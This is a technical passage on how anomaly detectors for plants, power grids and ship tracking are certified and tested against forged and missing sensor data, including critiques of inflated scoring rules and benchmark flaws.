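The same vote can cover missing sensors. If a model abstains when its sensor stops reporting, the majority loses at most one vote. A forged sensor can do twice the damage, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A lead of $g$ votes therefore survives $\rho$ forged and $m$ missing sensors as long as

$$2\rho+m<g$$

Under a simple extension of Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee, a lead of 11 can withstand three forgeries and four gaps together. The extension assumes that the operator knows which sensors are missing. If the server repeats stale values, each gap counts as a forgery.

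Estimators built on a plant's equations also need enough redundancy to lose twice as many sensors as are forged. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) proves that tolerating $\rho$ compromised sensors requires the system to remain "detectable" after any $2\rho$ sensors are removed, meaning that any part of the plant's state that the remaining sensors can't determine dies away by itself. Under this condition, the proposed estimator's error stays bounded however large the forged values are. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) determined how many sensors in a linear system can be attacked while still allowing exact recovery of its state.

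Five gauges on one tank can tolerate two forgeries because the other three gauges agree. If one gauge is missing, the remaining four can tolerate only one forgery, since two could produce a tie. In the triangle of grid meters, removing any two leaves one meter to determine two unknown angles, so the operator can't correct even one forgery. Unlike the voting methods, these guarantees require accurate equations.

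Training on incomplete data is easier but gives weaker assurance. *Random Channel Ablation for Robust Hand Gesture Classification with Multimodal Biosignals* (2024) hides random channels during training so that a classifier can handle the loss of up to 25% of them. The paper considers only random loss, but someone deliberately withholding data can remove the most informative channels.

*RS-Del* (2023) addresses missing messages rather than missing sensors, certifying sequence classifiers against a limited number of deletions, insertions and substitutions. It classifies many copies of the sequence, each with elements deleted at random, and takes a majority vote. An altered element can affect a copy's classification only if it survives the deletion. If each element is deleted with probability 0.99, the chance that $r$ altered elements all disappear is $0.99^r$, which falls below one half at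 $r = 69$. Even a unanimous vote would therefore cover only 68 missing messages, about 11 minutes of reports from a ship that transmits every ten seconds. The classifier would also have to work from about 1% of the messages.

### When the majority misses the anomaly

Voting suits images better than plant data, because most parts of a picture help to identify the object, while an anomaly in a plant may show up in only a few sensors. Suppose 82 models each watch one sensor, and an open drain valve disturbs five of them. The vote is 77 to 5 for "no alert", which is wrong, and the certificate guarantees that this decision won't change even if an attacker forges 35 sensors.

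An operator could instead raise an alert whenever at least three models vote for one. Forging two of the five votes would then not prevent the alert, but any three faulty or forged sensors could cause a false alarm.

Splitting sensors into separate groups also discards the relations between them that exposed partial replay. If one model receives only a pump's data and another only the pressure downstream, neither can detect a mismatch between the two. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that splitting the inputs loses such interactions. Larger groups preserve more of them but leave fewer votes, which makes the guarantee smaller. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off on a plant's anomaly detector.

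## Testing a detector on forged and missing data

When no certificate covers a forgery, an operator has to rely on tests. But a common way of scoring anomaly detectors can make random alerts look like excellent detection and hide most of what a forger achieves.

### How random alerts can score 0.95

Many anomalies last for hundreds of time steps. Point adjustment, a scoring rule that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts a single alert anywhere in an anomalous stretch as detecting every step of it. The usual justification, given in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that an operator who gets one correct alert can examine the surrounding data and find the rest of the anomaly.

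Suppose a recording has 100,000 steps, including 20 anomalies of 500 steps each. A detector raises alerts at a random 1% of the steps, regardless of the data, so about 100 alerts fall inside anomalies and 900 outside. The chance that an anomaly contains no alert is $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. With point adjustment, about 99% of the anomalous steps therefore count as detected, which raises the number of true alerts from 100 to about 9,930 while the number of false alerts stays at 900. The table shows how this detector scores under several rules.

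| Scoring rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each step counts separately | 1% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 99% | 92% | 0.95 |
| Point adjustment for recall only | 99% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Point adjustment only if an alert comes in the first 10 steps | 10% | 52% | 0.16 |
| Each anomaly counts once, whatever its length | 99% | 2% | 0.04 |

*Navigating the Metric Maze* describes the third and fourth rules. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) combines a limit on delay with the rule in the last row, which comes closest to an operator's experience. The random detector raises an alert during nearly every anomaly, but the operator would have to check about 45 false alerts for each real anomaly.

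*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, showed that this happens on real data. Random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, compared with 0.216 and 0.109 without adjustment. Even the unadjusted figures need a baseline, such as a detector that raises an alert at every step. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the anomalous share $a$, so its F1 is $2a/(1+a)$. About 12% of SWaT's test data are anomalous, so this detector's F1 there is about 0.21, roughly the same as for random scores without adjustment.

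Kim and colleagues proposed adjusting a stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it, a rule known as PA%K. With K at 20, the random detector would need 100 alerts in a stretch where it averages five, so it gets no adjustment and its F1 stays at 0.02.

The size of the inflation depends on how long the anomalies last. If the anomalies in the example lasted 20 steps instead of 500, and still made up 10% of the data, the random detector's adjusted F1 would be 0.29. Adjusted scores from two data sets are therefore hard to compare, even for the same detector.

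Point adjustment is especially unsuitable for testing forgeries. Suppose a detector flags 350 of an anomaly's 500 steps, and a forger then hides all but the anomaly's last three steps, which the detector still flags. Unadjusted recall falls from 70% to 0.6%, but adjusted recall stays at 100%. Adjusted recall also doesn't reflect the delay in the first alert, which now comes 497 steps into the anomaly. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) criticises adjusted scores for ignoring such delays.

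### Benchmarks and scoring in 2026

The test data can also be misleading. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), Wu and Keogh describe four faults in the standard archives: anomalies that are too easy to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies that tend to come at the end of a recording. The last fault arises because engineers often record a machine until it breaks. A program therefore has an excellent chance of being right if it labels the final point as anomalous without analyzing the data.

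Wu and Keogh therefore argue that a high score on these archives is not impressive. They say an F1 of 1.0 would suggest an error, since a detector could only get that score by reproducing the wrong labels, and that decades-old algorithms could probably reach 0.9. The archives they criticize include the NASA spacecraft recordings, which researchers still used in 2026 to test the certificate based on time warping.

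Liu and Paparrizos published a replacement benchmark, TSB-AD, in 2024. According to *LEAP* (2026), it contains 1,070 inspected series from 40 data sets. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that researchers tune detectors on 48 single-variable and 20 multivariable series, then evaluate them on another 350 single-variable and 180 multivariable series. The main score, VUS-PR, is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over different tolerances for alerts that come slightly early or late.

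Scores on TSB-AD are much lower than adjusted F1 scores. In the results that *LEAP* compiles for series with several variables, the best detector that compares new data with a bank of stored patterns reaches a VUS-PR of 0.48, and the best deep forecasting model reaches 0.41. VUS-PR and F1 measure different things, so the gap can't be used to measure how far the older scores were inflated, but it does suggest that the task is far from solved.

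VUS-PR has its own weakness, because a wider tolerance also gives more credit to chance hits. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes correcting for this with the score $V_{\text{rand}}$ that a random detector would get:

$$\mathrm{Adj}(V)=\frac{V-\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}{V_{\max}-\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{rand}}]}$$

If a detector scores 0.48 where random alerts would average 0.10 and a perfect detector 1, its corrected score is 0.42.

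*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tests whether random detectors can still reach high scores under the newer measures, using 250 series with one anomaly each. A random detector succeeded on a series if it reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The table shows the share of series on which it succeeded for each number of random runs a researcher could choose from.

| Measure | One run | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
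| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliation F1 (credit for alerts near an anomaly in time) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

VUS-ROC is based on recall and the false alarm rate. With only one anomaly in a series, a random detector's score varies widely around its average, so the best of many runs can be high. Precision can't rise this way when only about 0.3% of the steps are anomalous, because nearly all random alerts are false. The six real detectors were fairly traditional, and stronger ones would have been harder for random runs to match. Still, anyone who trains a detector with ten random starting points and publishes only the best result benefits from the same effect.

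Papers still differ on whether to use point adjustment. *PaAno* (2026) drops it, while *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports adjusted F1 alongside plain F1 and a score based on PA%K. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* says it remains unclear which detection methods perform best, largely because evaluation is flawed.

### Setting up the test

Even a better score describes only the test data. To test how a detector copes with forgery, an operator should first write down what the attacker can do. For an invented plant with 40 sensors, the operator might write that the attacker has broken into one controller with four sensors, can change or block their readings on the way to the server, and has recorded two weeks of traffic. The operator should also note whether the attacker knows the threshold, whether forged readings can enter the data used for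 retraining, and what the attacker wants to hide. Without this description, a recall of 0.12 could mean that the detector is weak or that the attacker controlled everything.

The operator then splits the data by date. For example, the operator could train the detector on January to June, set the threshold on July and August, and begin the test in September. The operator should drop windows that straddle a boundary, since they put the same readings on both sides. Random splits inflate a detector's scores, as they did in the power grid tests by Hoque and colleagues.

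If the detector will run at several sites, data from at least one site should be kept out of training and used for testing. False alarms can multiply at a new location, as they did for the GPS spoofing detectors in cars. The operator should also set the threshold before the test, because in daily use nobody can choose it after seeing the correct labels.

A sound test probably needs at least two sources of data, one for measuring false alarms and another for attacks. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) recommend measuring false alarms on data from a working plant, because simulations leave out much of what makes real readings irregular. But no operator will let a tester attack a working plant. Testers can run some attacks on a testbed, but not those that would break its equipment, such as switching pumps on and off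 rapidly. They can run any attack in a simulation.

### From simple forgeries to adaptive ones

A sensible first test uses forgeries that need no knowledge of the detector, such as constant values, random values, replayed readings and stale data. A detector that fails this test needs no further testing. These forgeries are very easy to produce, and they defeated most of the water plant detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer tested.

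Passing these tests proves little, though, as Urbina and colleagues show with an example from the SWaT testbed. A pump adds acid to the water whenever a sensor reads a pH above 7.05. They forged a high pH reading, so the pump kept running and the water became dangerously acidic. They also blocked commands to stop the pump and forged its status to show that it was off.

One version of Urbina and colleagues' detector judged each prediction error separately and missed the attack on the pump. Another added up errors over time and caught both attacks, as well as several random ones. Its recall in a test based on those attacks would have been 100%. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model and the threshold and keeps every forged reading just inside the limit, which by definition makes recall against that attacker zero.

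A forger can also aim for plausibility without knowing the detector. *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (Shui, Chou and colleagues, 2025) simulates a roadside station that tracks cars by radio echoes. The attacker puts up a panel that reflects the station's signal with altered timing, which makes a car appear to move at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction. A single false position would be easy to spot, so the attacker trains a program to choose a sequence of reflections that adds up to a believable journey, with acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared.

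Two detectors were tested on 120 normal and 120 forged journeys. One compressed each journey into a short description and flagged the journey if its description was far from the clusters formed by normal journeys. It was 20.83% accurate. The other learned rules about where a car should be during certain parts of a journey, and was 74.17% accurate.

It's unclear from the text whether these figures cover all 240 journeys or only the forged ones. If they cover all 240, a detector that never raised an alert would score 50%, far above the clustering detector's 20.83%. It's more likely that the clustering detector caught 25 of the 120 forged journeys and the rule-based one caught 89. In that case the percentages are recall, and the false alarm rates are unknown. The attacker designed the forged journeys to satisfy limits on motion and didn't try to satisfy the learned rules, so the 74% was not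 measured against an attacker who adapted to the detector.

### Damage without an alert

An adaptive attacker designs a new forgery for each threshold and always stays below it, so changing the threshold doesn't help to measure how well a detector works against the attacker. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure how much damage the attacker can do without causing an alert, and compare this with the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less undetected damage.

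Let $r_k$ be the difference between the predicted and the reported value at step $k$. A detector that judges each step separately alerts when $|r_k|>\tau$. A detector that adds up errors keeps a running sum, much like the one used for ships' radio fingerprints:

$$S_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\;S_k+|r_k|-\delta\right)$$

and alerts when $S$ exceeds its own threshold $\tau$. The allowance $\delta$ stops the sum from growing during normal operation.

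In an invented example, a model predicts each pressure reading from the one before, so its predictions follow a forger's false values. If the first detector's threshold is 0.05 bar, the forger can shift the reading by 0.05 bar at every step, which adds up to 3 bar after 60 steps. The second detector has a threshold of $\tau=0.2$ bar and an allowance of $\delta=0.01$ bar per step. The forger can use up the whole threshold with a first shift of 0.21 bar, but can then add only 0.01 bar per step, for a total of 0.80 bar after 60 steps. Neither detector ever detects the attack, but if both raise one false alarm a day, the second is clearly better because it limits the forger to a smaller total shift.

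Urbina and colleagues applied the measure to a tank in the testbed. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so an attacker must hide a 0.3-metre rise to cause an overflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. When the detector judged each step separately, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The running sum prevented a spill at a setting that gave 170 minutes between false alarms.

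The average of 170 minutes between false alarms is uncertain because it is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal recording. The true average could plausibly be between one hour and 13 hours. An operator who wants to confirm a rate of one false alarm a week needs months of normal data.

Urbina and colleagues compared three models of the process under the pH attack. The acid starts to damage the plant's membranes when the pH falls below 5. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to reach that point with the most detailed model, and less than three with the other two. The settings used in this comparison produced a false alarm at least every few minutes, which no operator would accept. The attacker in the test also took the largest possible step each time, and one who plans further ahead might do more damage.

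The measure also works for withheld data. Suppose a tank's level rises by half a metre an hour, and the operator's software repeats the last value for up to 20 minutes before it reports a lost sensor. An attacker who blocks the reading for just under 20 minutes can hide a rise of about 0.17 metres. The operator faces the same trade-off, because a shorter limit would reduce the hidden rise but cause more false alarms from harmless interruptions.

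### Removing data realistically

Real outages come in blocks, but the easiest way to test a detector on missing data is to delete readings at random. Suppose a sensor loses 10% of a day's readings and an anomaly lasts 30 minutes. If each minute's reading goes missing independently, the chance of losing all 30 is $0.1^{30}$, which is practically zero. If the sensor instead fails once a day for 144 minutes, the chance that the outage covers the whole anomaly is $(144-30)/1{,}440$, or about 8%. An attacker who chooses when to block the sensor can raise that chance to 100%, and 144 minutes is long enough to hide four such anomalies.

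A tester can create realistic blocks of missing data from the plant's own records by noting when past outages happened and which sensors they affected, then deleting the same readings from a complete recording. This preserves the length of the outages and the tendency of neighbouring sensors to fail together. However, the deleted readings can come from times when the cause of the outage was absent, so if storms interrupt the radio link, the tester should delete data from other stormy days.

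After testing with recorded outages, the tester should simulate the gaps an attacker would choose. The attacker described in the written statement can block four sensors, so the test should block whichever of them show the anomaly most clearly, for exactly as long as the anomaly lasts. The tester also has to delete readings during normal operation. Otherwise every gap in the test would contain an anomaly, and a detector could get a perfect score by raising an alert whenever data are missing.

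### Scoring with some inputs missing

The effect of a gap on a detector depends on how the software handles it. *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (Dietterich and Zemicheal, 2018) compared five methods for handling missing values, using three detectors: an isolation forest; LODA, which averages many simple histograms; and EGMM, which describes normal data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

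| Method | What it does with a missing value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean imputation | fills in the overall average | usually worse than the next method |
| MAP imputation | fills in the most likely value given the other readings | good for all three, best for LODA |
| Proportional distribution | follows both branches of a tree and averages the results | recommended for isolation forest |
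| Reduction | uses only small detectors that don't need the value | poor for isolation forest and LODA |
| Marginalisation | calculates how likely the remaining readings are on their own | recommended for EGMM |

In one example, two readings normally rise and fall together. The second reading is −3.2 and the first is missing. The first reading's overall average is −1.20, but it is usually about −2.31 when the second is −3.2. Filling in −1.20 creates a combination that rarely occurs in the data, so the detector may raise a false alarm about an ordinary case.

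The researchers deleted values completely at random, up to 80% of them in artificial data, and used benchmarks built from 13 real data sets. They measured how well each detector ranked anomalies above normal cases. Their results are a good guide for harmless gaps in tables of separate cases, but they don't cover long outages in a time series or an attacker who decides what goes missing.

If an attacker can block sensor readings, better imputation may be more dangerous. Suppose someone blocks the tank's outflow reading while the drain valve is open. Imputation fills in the most likely value given the normal inflow and level, which is the same value a forger would have sent. Marginalisation avoids inventing a value, but it can't recover the evidence if the missing sensor was the only one that showed the open valve.

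Marginalisation also complicates the choice of threshold. Dietterich and Zemicheal warn that likelihoods based on different numbers of readings aren't comparable. This hardly mattered in their experiments, where nearly every case had the same number of missing values, but in daily use the number varies. They suggest calculating how often normal data would produce a likelihood at least as low, and comparing those probabilities.

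An invented example shows how much the handling of missing sensors can matter. A plant has 16 sensors with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and an anomaly raises every reading by 1. The detector adds up each reading minus its average and alerts when the sum exceeds 9.3, which gives a false alarm rate of 1% and a recall of 95%. Then eight sensors stop reporting. If the software fills in their averages and keeps the threshold at 9.3, recall falls to 32% because only eight sensors can contribute to the sum. If it leaves them out and lowers the threshold to 6.6, recall is 69% and the false alarm rate is still 1%.

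Some models, such as the Norwegian shutdown detector, accept gaps directly, but they can learn to ignore them. The safest design probably keeps two scores, one for the readings that arrived and one for how unusual the gap is compared with recorded outages.

### Crossing forgery with coverage

Testing a detector on forged data and missing data separately can miss the worst cases, where both occur together. Suppose a forger in the 16-sensor plant makes some sensors send ordinary readings, with normal noise, during the anomaly, while other sensors are missing. The software leaves out the missing sensors and adjusts the threshold. The table gives recall and the average time until the first alert, assuming one independent check every ten minutes.

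| | No sensors forged | 4 forged | 8 forged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None missing | 95%, 10 minutes | 75%, 13 minutes | 37%, 27 minutes |
| 4 missing | 87%, 11 minutes | 49%, 20 minutes | 12%, 83 minutes |
| 8 missing | 69%, 14 minutes | 18%, 55 minutes | 1%, 17 hours |

Forging four sensors lowers recall by 20 percentage points, and losing eight lowers it by 26. When both happen, recall falls to 18%, well below the 49% or so expected from adding the two separate drops. The combined effect is larger because each missing sensor removes genuine data and gives the forged sensors a larger share of the sum.

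The false alarm rate is 1% in every cell here, but only because the threshold changes with the number of sensors. In a real test, the operator has to measure the false alarm rate on normal data with the same gaps. Each cell therefore needs to include recall, the false alarm rate and the delay.

An average over the whole table would also be misleading. In the example, the average recall is 49%, but an attacker who can forge four sensors and block eight will do both, reducing recall to 18%. For deliberate attacks, the operator should use the lowest recall in the table among the cases that the written statement allows. An average makes sense only for accidental faults, and it should be weighted by how often each level of coverage occurs.

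A table like this needs many anomalies. WADI contains 15 attacks, and if a detector catches about half of them, its recall is uncertain by roughly 25 percentage points either way. With 50 attacks in each cell, the uncertainty would still be about 14 points. Testers can reduce the noise by using the same attacks in every cell, so that differences between cells don't depend on which attacks happened to be easy.

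### What an alert is worth

Suppose a detector monitors 60,000 ships and has a false alarm rate of 1% per ship per day. On a typical day, 20 ships switch off their transponders to hide something, and the detector catches 80% of them. It raises 16 true alerts and about 600 false ones, so about 2.6% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes to check, a day's alerts take more than 100 hours.

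With the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would be 90% on a benchmark in which 10% of the cases are anomalous. Precision from a test therefore means little unless anomalies are as rare in the test as in practice. Partly for this reason, Urbina and colleagues prefer to measure the time between false alarms. For this fleet, a false alarm rate of 1% a day means a false alarm every 2.4 minutes.

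| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As tested | 16 | 600 | 2.6% |
| Forged positions cut recall to 20% | 4 | 600 | 0.7% |
| Poor reception doubles the false alarm rate | 16 | 1,200 | 1.3% |
| Detector's false alarm rate falls to 0.03% | 16 | 18 | 47% |
| Second source keeps 80% of true and 2% of false alerts | 13 | 12 | 52% |

Successful forgery lowers the number of alerts only from 616 to 604, which is well within ordinary variation. Poor reception has a much more obvious effect, and an operator might respond by raising the threshold, which would make forgery even easier.

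Adding a second source of evidence, such as a radar image, can reduce false alerts more than improving the detector, as long as the two make independent errors. The reduction will be much smaller if both depend on the same satellites or if the second source doesn't cover the area.

### Tests that combine forgery with gaps

Power grid researchers have come closest to a full test, although Li, Xiao and colleagues reported only F1. The table compares their test with several others.

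| Test | Forgery | Gaps | Both at once? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Xiao and colleagues, power grids | hidden in meter noise | several numbers of missing meters | yes |
| Hoque and colleagues, power grid | adapted to the detector | some lines unmetered | yes |
| Erba and Tippenhauer, water plants | several simple kinds | stale readings as one kind of forgery | no, each kind separately |
| Raymaker and colleagues, GPS spoofing | real incidents | stricter limit on time between reports | partly |
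| Shui and colleagues, roadside sensing | believable journeys | none | no |
| Bernabé and colleagues, ship transponders | none | real satellite gaps | no |
| Dietterich and Zemicheal, general data | none | values deleted at random | no |

The test by Raymaker and colleagues is only partial because they didn't delete any reports from ships under attack, so the effect of poorer reception is still an estimate.

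A similar test for water plants would need little new material, because Erba and colleagues have already simulated the 14 BATADAL attacks with forged readings from a single controller. The simulated network has nine controllers, so forging one controller's readings while blocking another's gives 72 combinations, or 1,008 runs across all attacks. Each run would use an existing simulation and a detector that processes a window in milliseconds.
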